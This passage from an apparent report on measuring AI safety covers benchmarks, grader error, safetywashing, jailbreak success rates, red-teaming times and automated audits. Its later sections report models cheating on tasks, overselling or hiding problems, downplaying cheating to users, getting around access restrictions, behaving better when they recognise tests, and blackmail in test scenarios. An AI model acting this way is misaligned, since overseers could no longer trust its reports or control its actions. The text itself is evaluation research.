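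Written plans leave out the practical skill that laboratory work demands, so in the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Four of those with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect on completing the whole series. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a combined estimate, it was 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed on a typical task, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

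Such trials are better evidence about misuse than a model's score on biology questions, because they measure what people can do with the model's help. But a volunteer with a few weeks and little at stake may give up sooner than a determined attacker, and completing part of a task is only a step towards harm. The results also apply only to beginners, and a chatbot might help a trained scientist in other ways.

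Uplift trials go out of date quickly because recruiting people, running the experiments and analysing the results can take longer than developing the next model. When Active Site published its results in early 2026, newer models were already on sale. Clinical trials have the same problem, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their own result as a snapshot of one version. A misuse trial that finds no uplift provides little evidence about a more capable model, but one that finds substantial uplift is a reason to expect at least as much from later models unless their safeguards prevent it.

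## Safety benchmarks for language models

A safety benchmark needs only a set of prompts and a way to score the replies, whereas a misuse trial needs volunteers and months of work. A company can therefore run a benchmark on every new version of a model. But developers have not agreed on which benchmarks to use. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024.

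### From prompts to a grade

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and defamation. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that three suppliers produced 24,000 English prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, 2,000 for each kind of harm. Some imitate a user who asks directly, and others a user who knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, while MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test.

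The tested system gives one reply to each prompt, with no follow-up questions. A *grader*, an AI model that labels other models' outputs under fixed instructions, then classifies the reply as following or breaking the benchmark's written rules. AILuminate combines several graders. MLCommons keeps their identities secret because a developer could otherwise use the same graders to filter out replies that would lose points.

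Some of the rules are easy to check but less relevant to harm. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, graders look for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy. A response that suggests seeing a doctor can therefore pass even if its medical advice is wrong, and correct advice fails without such a disclaimer.

The score is the percentage of replies that break the rules. MLCommons then divides it by the score of a reference system:

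relative ratio = system's score / reference score

MLCommons takes the two best-performing freely downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. The ratio determines every grade except the highest. The last column gives the cut-offs in MLCommons' newer test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

| Grade | Rule | Replies that break the rules |
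|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference score | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference score | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | Over 46.3% |

These cut-offs imply a reference score of about 15.4%. A system that broke the rules in 1,200 of 12,000 replies would score 10%, which is 0.65 times the reference score, and be graded Good. A system can also earn that grade while breaking the rules in more than a fifth of its replies.

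MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems from 2024. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Two models from the French company Mistral rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their output, so a grade can depend on the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* compares 39 newer results with and without jailbreaks. MLCommons reports that every system scored worse under attack. Twenty-nine fell by one grade and six by two, and none was graded above Good. MLCommons has not named the systems, so outsiders can't use these results to check whether a developer's models have improved.

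AILuminate's score also does not measure usefulness, so a system that refused every request would get the top score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The index leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context.

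### How grader errors affect the score

Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate. They designed the graders to miss as few harmful replies as possible, which causes many false alarms.

Suppose the graders catch 90% of harmful replies but also flag 5% of harmless ones. Model A replies harmfully to 1% of prompts, and model B to 0.5%. Their measured scores are

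A: 0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.85%

B: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 99.5% = 5.43%

Model B gives half as many harmful replies, but its score is only 7% lower. Even with 12,000 prompts, a gap that small could be due to chance.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the bias affects grades much less because the reference system shares it. That helps little in this example. If model A were the reference, model B's ratio would be 0.93 instead of 0.5, so it would get Good instead of Very Good. Even a model that never replied harmfully would score 5% and miss Excellent. As models become safer, false alarms make up more of their score. People could check the flagged replies by hand, about 600 of them for a perfectly safe model.

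A poorly chosen formula can distort results even when every label is correct. R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work, uses a score called F1. It combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, for a score of

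F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that this beats five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

### What 210 benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 170 (81%) test only for known risks, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 look for new forms of risks that researchers already expect. Five cover problems well known elsewhere in machine learning but usually overlooked in safety tests, such as models failing on data unlike their training data. Only two look for problems nobody has anticipated.

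Most benchmarks also ignore the severity of failures. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Under pass or fail scoring, a model that gave 50 recipes for nerve gas would appear to be a 50% improvement on an earlier version that gave 100 insults.

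About two thirds of the benchmarks (143) test one prompt and one reply at a time. They can't detect harm that builds over a long conversation, such as a chatbot gradually coming to agree with a user's delusion. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as approximate.

### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

AILuminate has the same number of prompts for each kind of harm, but people make some of these requests far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

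calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The example uses refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and the mix of requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table applies the formula to these figures.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million requests | Result printed in the paper, per million |
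|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 | 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 | 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 | 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 | 1,200 |

The last two printed results do not follow from the formula, which gives about 0.0015 for violence and extremism and 0.009 for sexual content. Two rows appear to have been mixed up, because the paper's appendix lists refusal rates of 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence and extremism. With those rates, the formula gives 11,500 per million for sexual content and 1,200 per million for violence and extremism, which are the printed results in the opposite order.

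With either set of rates, the model would answer roughly 800 to 1,000 times as many requests for sexual content as requests about self-harm, although its refusal rates for the two categories differ by less than 20 percentage points. The calculation assumes the model refuses real requests as often as the benchmark's prompts, and that WildChat's users are typical. It also counts a request as answered whenever the model doesn't refuse it, even if the reply is harmless.

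Frequency still does not measure severity, since 11 bad replies about self-harm may matter more than 9,000 sexual ones. In a second example, Yu and colleagues include the size of the loss by estimating the yearly cost of copyright claims for a chatbot with 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million queries a year. They assume that 1% of queries are relevant jailbreak attempts, 0.6% of these succeed, 0.2% of successes lead to a legal claim, and a typical claim costs $31,591. The result is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000. This is only a rough guide to scale because the 1% figure covers jailbreak attempts on any subject, not just copyright.

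A third example is an estimate of the potential harm from poor replies to American teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 replied inadequately to the same share of prompts about suicide attempts (12.5%), but the estimated total harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The larger total is a reason to improve ChatGPT first, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT's replies are more dangerous.

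### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise simply because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety. The paper tests how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability.

They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the results on the same scale. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of benchmarks that varies most between models. If B is the table of results and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

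capability score = B × PC₁

This single score accounted for 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the *Spearman correlation* between the two rankings. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on safety. Four of them have a difference of one, so the squares add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 means no overall relationship, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

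Scores on two tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI grader judges answers to 80 questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so by this measure the alignment tests were hardly distinct from them. Many other safety benchmarks also correlated closely with capability, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones would.

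Differences in safety work could also explain these correlations. Newer models are usually more capable, but their developers have also done more safety work on them, so the two scores could rise together even if capability had no effect on safety. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which have not yet been trained to be chatbots, are partial evidence against this explanation. Their MT-Bench scores still had a correlation of 0.64 with capability. Ren and colleagues also argue that safety research should achieve more than ordinary development would anyway. If a score rises with capability for whatever reason, it is a poor measure of what the research added.

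Users benefit from fewer dangerous mistakes, whether the improvement comes from safety research or from a more capable model. But greater capability can also make deliberate misuse more harmful, as Ren and colleagues point out, so progress on accidents may not carry over to misuse. Comparing copies of one model with and without extra safety training would better test what the training achieves.

### What later studies found

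Later studies that tested for harmful behaviour mostly found a weaker link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the most capable models often had lower safety scores.

Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with three other measures. They first tested models from 2024 and 2025, then added newer models for the two safety measures.

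| Measure | Correlation with knowledge, first 20 or 21 models | Correlation with knowledge, all 40 or 41 models |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulated retail tasks | 0.60 | – |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting three jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Models with more knowledge did better at ordinary tasks, but knowledge had no consistent relationship with safety. Wang and colleagues also compared models from the same developer, which partly controls for differences in how much safety work companies do. The average correlations between knowledge and safety were again weak, at −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Models with similar knowledge but different developers often differed in safety.

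*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, found a similar pattern in newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) found that safety training reduced AI agents' vulnerability by more than capability gains alone would predict.

The strength of the link therefore depends on what a benchmark measures. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mostly reward helpful answers, which take skill to give, whereas a model needs little skill to refuse a harmful request.

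Safety benchmarks can rank the same models differently. Wang and colleagues ran 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of safe records as safe, the lowest share of any model tested. The results differ partly because the benchmarks test different behaviour, and partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well.

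### Why scores from different years may not be comparable

A benchmark stops measuring progress once most models get nearly perfect scores, a problem called *saturation*. When Wang and colleagues tried a single well-known jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request. With 50 prompts, by the rule of three, each of those models could still have a failure rate of up to 6%, so the test could miss large differences between them. No model had a perfect score when results were averaged over three jailbreaks.

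Replacing a saturated test solves that problem but makes results harder to compare over time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known science test from its capability index because the test had become saturated. Scores from the new index cannot be compared directly with scores from the old one, so evaluators have to run the same models on both to connect them.

Test prompts can also leak into training data. A model trained on them may learn to refuse those particular requests without becoming safer overall. MLCommons holds some prompts in reserve so that it can swap them in and check for this. If a model does much worse on new prompts of the same kind and difficulty, its old score probably overstated its safety. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its capability index on tests with private questions or answers. However, outsiders can't check whether hidden prompts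 are realistic or well written.

Changes to the graders can also look like progress. If MLCommons cut its graders' false alarm rate from 5% to 2%, model A's rate in the earlier example would fall from 5.85% to 2.88% even if its replies stayed the same. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by storing old replies and running the new graders on them.

AILuminate's grades are also hard to compare over time because they depend on a reference system that MLCommons expects to improve. A system that breaks the rules in 10% of its replies gets a Good grade when the reference system breaks them in 15.4%. If the reference figure fell to 5%, the same system would get Fair, even if it had improved to 8%. The raw percentages are more useful than the grades for tracking trends, provided that the prompts and graders stay the same.

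### Attack success rates

Studies of jailbreaks usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that get a harmful reply. Chouldechova and colleagues warned in 2025 that these rates often can't be compared, because studies define and measure success differently. For example, one study may score single attempts, while another may count a success if any of 50 attempts works.

The number of attempts can make a large difference. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If every attempt had the same chance p and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

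1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. A study that counted 50 attempts as one attack would therefore report far higher rates for the same models, and the ratio between the two rates would shrink from about four to less than two. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests may never work and attackers learn from failure.

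How safe a model looks also depends on the attacks used to test it. In an early experiment that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. Another possible measure of safety is the time attackers need to find a jailbreak, but this also depends on their skill.

Studies may also compare systems that are set up differently. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' own services and runs downloadable models without safety filters. This reasonably represents a determined attacker, who can leave the filter off, but a gap between two models may then come from a filter rather than from their training.

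### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for measurement if the model behaves better when it recognises a test than in real use. Blunt traps, such as a direct request for bomb-making instructions, may be easy to recognise.

Suppose two models misbehave in 4% of cases when they don't recognise a test and in 0.5% when they do. The older model recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 80%. Their test results would be

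older model: 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.3%

newer model: 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.2%

The measured failure rate has fallen by 64%, although both models would misbehave in 4% of real cases. A more capable model may be better at spotting tests, so the test could underestimate real failures by more over time, which would look like steady progress.

A model can mention a test without changing its behaviour because of it. To check whether the behaviour changes, researchers can give the model the same request with and without signs of a test and compare the results. They can also use more realistic prompts, and studies have measured how often models still take simulated and real conversations for tests.

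### Checking scores against harm in use

The most direct way to validate a safety benchmark is to show that its scores predict harm in real use. Researchers could test a group of models before release, then measure the same kind of harm in samples of real conversations. They would need to compare similar requests, because one model may have more vulnerable users than another. If a new version scored better, the rate of harm should fall by about the predicted amount.

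Agreement between two benchmarks is weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for knowledge, with a range from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether models comply with harmful requests, so they could agree and still poorly predict what happens to users. Wang and colleagues state that none of their outside measures estimates harm in use.

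A validation study would also need a fairly large number of models. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and one R-Judge measure among seven models, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

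Researchers could already check predictions from Yu and colleagues' formula. Using the refusal rates in the paper's appendix, the formula predicts that Claude 3 Haiku would answer about 11,500 requests for sexual content per million and about 1,200 for violence and extremism. A company with access to its conversation records could count how many such requests its model answered and have people judge how many of the replies were harmful. The medical studies give a reason to do this even when test scores look good. Epic had reported an AUC of at least 0.76 for its sepsis model, but researchers who compared the model's warnings with patients' outcomes at their own hospital found an AUC of 0.63.

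## Stress tests by expert attackers and automated auditors

Benchmarks can miss failures that a determined attacker would find quickly. In *red-teaming*, skilled people try to make a system fail or misbehave, and they change their approach when an attempt doesn't work. They usually succeed eventually, so researchers measure how much effort it takes. In the newer method of *automated auditing*, an AI model does the probing, which makes it practical to run the same search on many models.

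### Effort as a measure of safety

Safe makers have long used this kind of measure. A safe rated TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of attack by professional testers using common hand and power tools. Someone could still open it, but a burglar would probably need more than half an hour, which might give the police time to arrive.

The rating is useful because the testers' skill, their tools, the time limit and the target are the same for every safe. These conditions are harder to keep the same in tests of AI models. Experts work faster than novices and improve with practice. Counting only the hours people work also leaves out the work done by software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes government testers using a program that sent a chatbot thousands of prompts. The target may be a model alone or a model with filters around it, and the goal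 may be one dangerous answer or reliable answers to many questions.

Testers may also have access that outsiders lack. To test its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave British government testers unreleased prototypes, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off some protections. An outsider with the same skill would probably need longer to get past the safeguards. If a company gives testers more access one year than the next, its safeguards may seem to have improved when they haven't.

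The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak measures protection only until someone publishes the jailbreak. Anyone can then use it within minutes, even if it took hours to find. Protection then depends on how quickly the company fixes the weakness, and nobody can fix it in copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

### The UK institute's results

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested leading models since 2023. Its red team looks for *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The team found one in every system it tested, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

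With one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness and get answers about biological misuse. Doing the same with another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives more such comparisons. Davies leads the institute's red team and calls expert time a "pretty rough metric".

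| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |
| Company, recent models (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

### How far one pair of models supports a trend

Recent models from different companies can differ tenfold, so part of the 40-fold gap may reflect which companies made the two systems. UK AISI doesn't name them. The two times also measure somewhat different things, since one expert could look up an attack and the other had to invent one. The first system might have taken much longer to break if nobody had published the earlier weakness.

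Luck matters too. Suppose that each minute of work has the same chance of success, however long the expert has already tried. If two systems are equally hard to break, the probability that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is

1 / (1 + r)

Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so the probability is 1/43, or about 2%. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from just above 1 to about 1,600. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the pair as if the institute had chosen it before seeing the results.

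The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. UK AISI is more careful, noting that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse are measured. The result is good evidence that a company can make one kind of misuse much harder, but it can't show how fast safeguards are improving across the industry.

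The institute also warns that whether a model answers a request may be a poor guide to risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Jailbreak time is a precursor measure, and its link to actual harm is still unknown.

### Capability and resistance to attack

UK AISI found only a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. It used data from a public competition, run with the testing company Gray Swan, in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. A straight line fitted to the GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

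An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, close to the 0.34 that Wang and colleagues found between knowledge and resisting jailbreaks. More capable models tend to be slightly harder to break, but that doesn't explain 10-fold or 40-fold differences. Davies attributes those mainly to the money and work that companies put into filters and safety training. Jailbreak resistance is less open to safetywashing than many benchmark scores, because making a model more capable is unlikely to raise it much.

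### Jailbreak tests in 2026

In spring 2026, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version of them worked.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests on the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one before release, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

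These times can't be combined with the 2025 comparison to show a trend, because they concern hacking instead of biology. Attackers' tools had also improved. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an automated method, announced in February 2026, for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If testers now work faster, a system that takes them six hours to break may be better protected than one that took six hours a year earlier.

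FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, kept more of the conditions constant in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran the same automated toolkit against four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a category such as chemical weapons or hacking.

Breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every category and $24 for hacking alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. All four models faced the same attacks, so these results are much better evidence of a difference between companies than a comparison of hours from separate tests.

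Other methods could break GPT-5.6 Sol for much less than the $14,000. UK AISI's experts broke its safeguards against hacking within hours, and a few hours of expert work would usually cost far less than that. The experts had inside information that ordinary attackers lack, but they could also learn from each failure, which FAR.AI's basic toolkit didn't do. FAR.AI describes its results as a floor and warns that a skilled attacker could find many more jailbreaks.

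OpenAI's own automated search also missed weaknesses that people then found. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. The best one let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI's fixes, that jailbreak worked on none of the tasks, but UK AISI still found other jailbreaks.

### Old attacks on new models

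OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted more of a fixed set of attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did. For attacks seeking high-risk biological help, the share resisted rose from 5.8% to 97.3%. For hacking, it rose from 59.0% to 91.5%.

OpenAI built the set using automated attackers instructed to break earlier models, which exaggerates the gap. Suppose two models each give in to 5% of all attacks, but not the same ones. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model will resist none of them and the new one may resist about 95%, although it is no safer overall. OpenAI took half the attacks from an attacker it hadn't used in Astra's training. This checks whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias against older models.

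Another comparison in the system card is fairer. Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. The attacks came from competitions held by April 2026, before OpenAI had released either model. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

Four private red-teaming firms also looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The value of that result depends on how long the firms tried and how skilled they were.

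### How Petri audits a model

Jailbreak tests mostly measure what happens when a user wants harmful help. Automated audits also look for *misalignment*, behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users want, such as lying about its work. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, runs these audits with three AI models. Researchers briefly describe a situation, such as one in which the target model will be shut down unless it harms people. An *auditor* model then plays the other parts in the scene and tries to make the target misbehave over many turns. A *judge* model scores the conversation from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and cooperation with misuse.

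Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each target through 181 scenarios, once with each of two auditors, which produced 362 conversations. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every conversation, giving 1,086 scores per target. Using several judges limits the effect of any one judge's preferences, but the scores are not independent, because each scenario produces six of them.

The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on how often the scenarios offer a chance to misbehave. Suppose a model lies in half of the scenarios where lying would help it, and each lie scores 1. If lying would help in 20 of 181 scenarios, the model's average score is 10/181, or 0.055. Adding 20 more such scenarios raises the score to 20/201, or 0.10, although the model hasn't changed. Petri 2.0 added 70 scenarios, so scores from the old and new sets can't be compared directly.

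Anthropic also made the scenarios more realistic to reduce evaluation awareness. The changes cut signs of this awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%, but made some temptations so subtle that models overlooked them. Several models then took fewer unprompted drastic actions, which could look like better behaviour.

### Falling scores and the case for optimism

Newer models did better than their predecessors on most of Petri's measures. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best overall results and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users about actions they hadn't asked it to take.

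Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, uses such audits in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) to argue that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He calls them the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. Misalignment scores fell from Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025 to Sonnet 4.5 in September, and fell again with Opus 4.5 in November. Models from OpenAI and Google improved around the same time, and GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5.

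This was encouraging because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Leike had worried that this would make models more deceptive, as some early results suggested. But fairly simple additions to the training data worked well. In tests of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down, harmful actions by Claude models fell to "essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

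By the rule of three, even a zero in 181 independent scenarios is compatible with a rate of up to 1.7%.

Leike thinks evaluation awareness explains a minor part of the improvement in Anthropic's models. When researchers removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, the model became less likely to recognise them and less misaligned. If the good scores had come mainly from recognising tests, misalignment should have risen.

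Leike also says that researchers could still read and understand what models were doing in January 2026, but warns that audits will be much harder to trust when they can't. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the online AI publication *Transformer*, reports the same concern from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

### Failures that audits may miss

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes the common view among AI company staff that present models are well aligned. On long, difficult tasks, the models oversold their work, hid problems, stopped early and sometimes cheated. The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5, which had done very well in Leike's audits, and Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher acknowledges giving the models unusually hard tasks, which makes such failures more common.

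AI reviewers often missed the cheating unless instructed to look for it, and even then they sometimes accepted a misleading account of the work. This is a problem for automated audits, which also use AI models as judges. If newer models get better at making bad work look good, these judges may give them higher scores for it.

Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic has overfitted to its own measures, meaning that its models have improved more in the situations it tests than in others. Leike confirms that audit results guide Anthropic's efforts to fix misalignment. Suppose a model has 100 failures in situations that an audit covers and 100 in situations it doesn't. If developers fix 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, failures on the audit fall by 90%, but total failures fall by only 50%.

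Testing a model in situations its developers did not have in mind during training can help detect overfitting. OpenAI built one such test after it finished training GPT-6 Astra. The test measures whether models try to get around warnings and access restrictions at work. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%, so at least some of the improvement carried over to a new test.

But UK AISI reported in September 2026 that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Both results can be correct, because a model may respect ordinary access restrictions and still act without authorisation during a hacking task, a difference that a single alignment score would hide.

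Tests of cheating also give conflicting results on whether models are improving. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the evaluation group METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. But in UK AISI's hacking tests, the model attempted to cheat in 12% of cases, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 15%. UK AISI also found, closely matching Redwood Research's complaint, that GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out its cheating when it described its work to users, even though it called this cheating in its private reasoning.

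Redwood Research gives a 70% chance that some of these problems will be much reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to check.

Improvement may not be enough if people trust models with more important work. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that models have become better aligned on several measures, but argues that the stakes are rising faster. If a model fails half as often but each failure does three times as much damage, expected harm rises by 50%.

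### Why ordinary chats give almost the same ranking

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that a test based on everyday conversations ranked models in nearly the same way as Petri, even though Petri's scenarios are meant to reveal rare and serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll, both OpenAI researchers, took 10,000 prompts from WildChat and had 15 models from four companies write new replies. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of what to look for.

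Eleven of the models also appeared in Leike's chart of audit scores. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both. The rankings therefore differ only in the position of one model, which is two places higher in one ranking than in the other.

One explanation is that each model has a general tendency to behave well or badly, both in ordinary chats and in extreme situations. If so, an easy-to-run test on everyday conversations could give early warning of more serious problems.

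Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as making things up, sounding too certain or agreeing to requests too readily. The two methods would then agree because they both measure ordinary quality, and Petri's ranking would be weaker evidence about deception or resistance to human control. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Researchers could learn more by ranking models only on the most serious kinds of misbehaviour that Petri scores and checking whether the two methods still agree.

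The rankings could also agree because newer models do better on both tests. Comparing models released at about the same time would reduce this effect.

The judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, since OpenAI also made the judge. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as the judge and got almost the same ranking, but this doesn't rule out a bias shared by both judges. They also had to work out the names of some models in Leike's chart from their release dates.

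A correlation between rankings also can't show how large the improvement was, because the order would be the same whether the best model failed half as often as the worst or a hundredth as often. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, so the agreement provides little evidence about the long, difficult tasks on which Redwood Research saw models cheat and oversell their work.

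## Failure rates measured in real chatbot conversations

Sheahan and Carroll gave models real prompts and judged the new replies, which can rank the models but doesn't show how often people receive a bad answer. A company that runs a chatbot can measure that frequency directly because it has the conversations and knows how many there were. The resulting rate is the closest evidence available for language models to a crash rate.

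### Turning conversations into a rate

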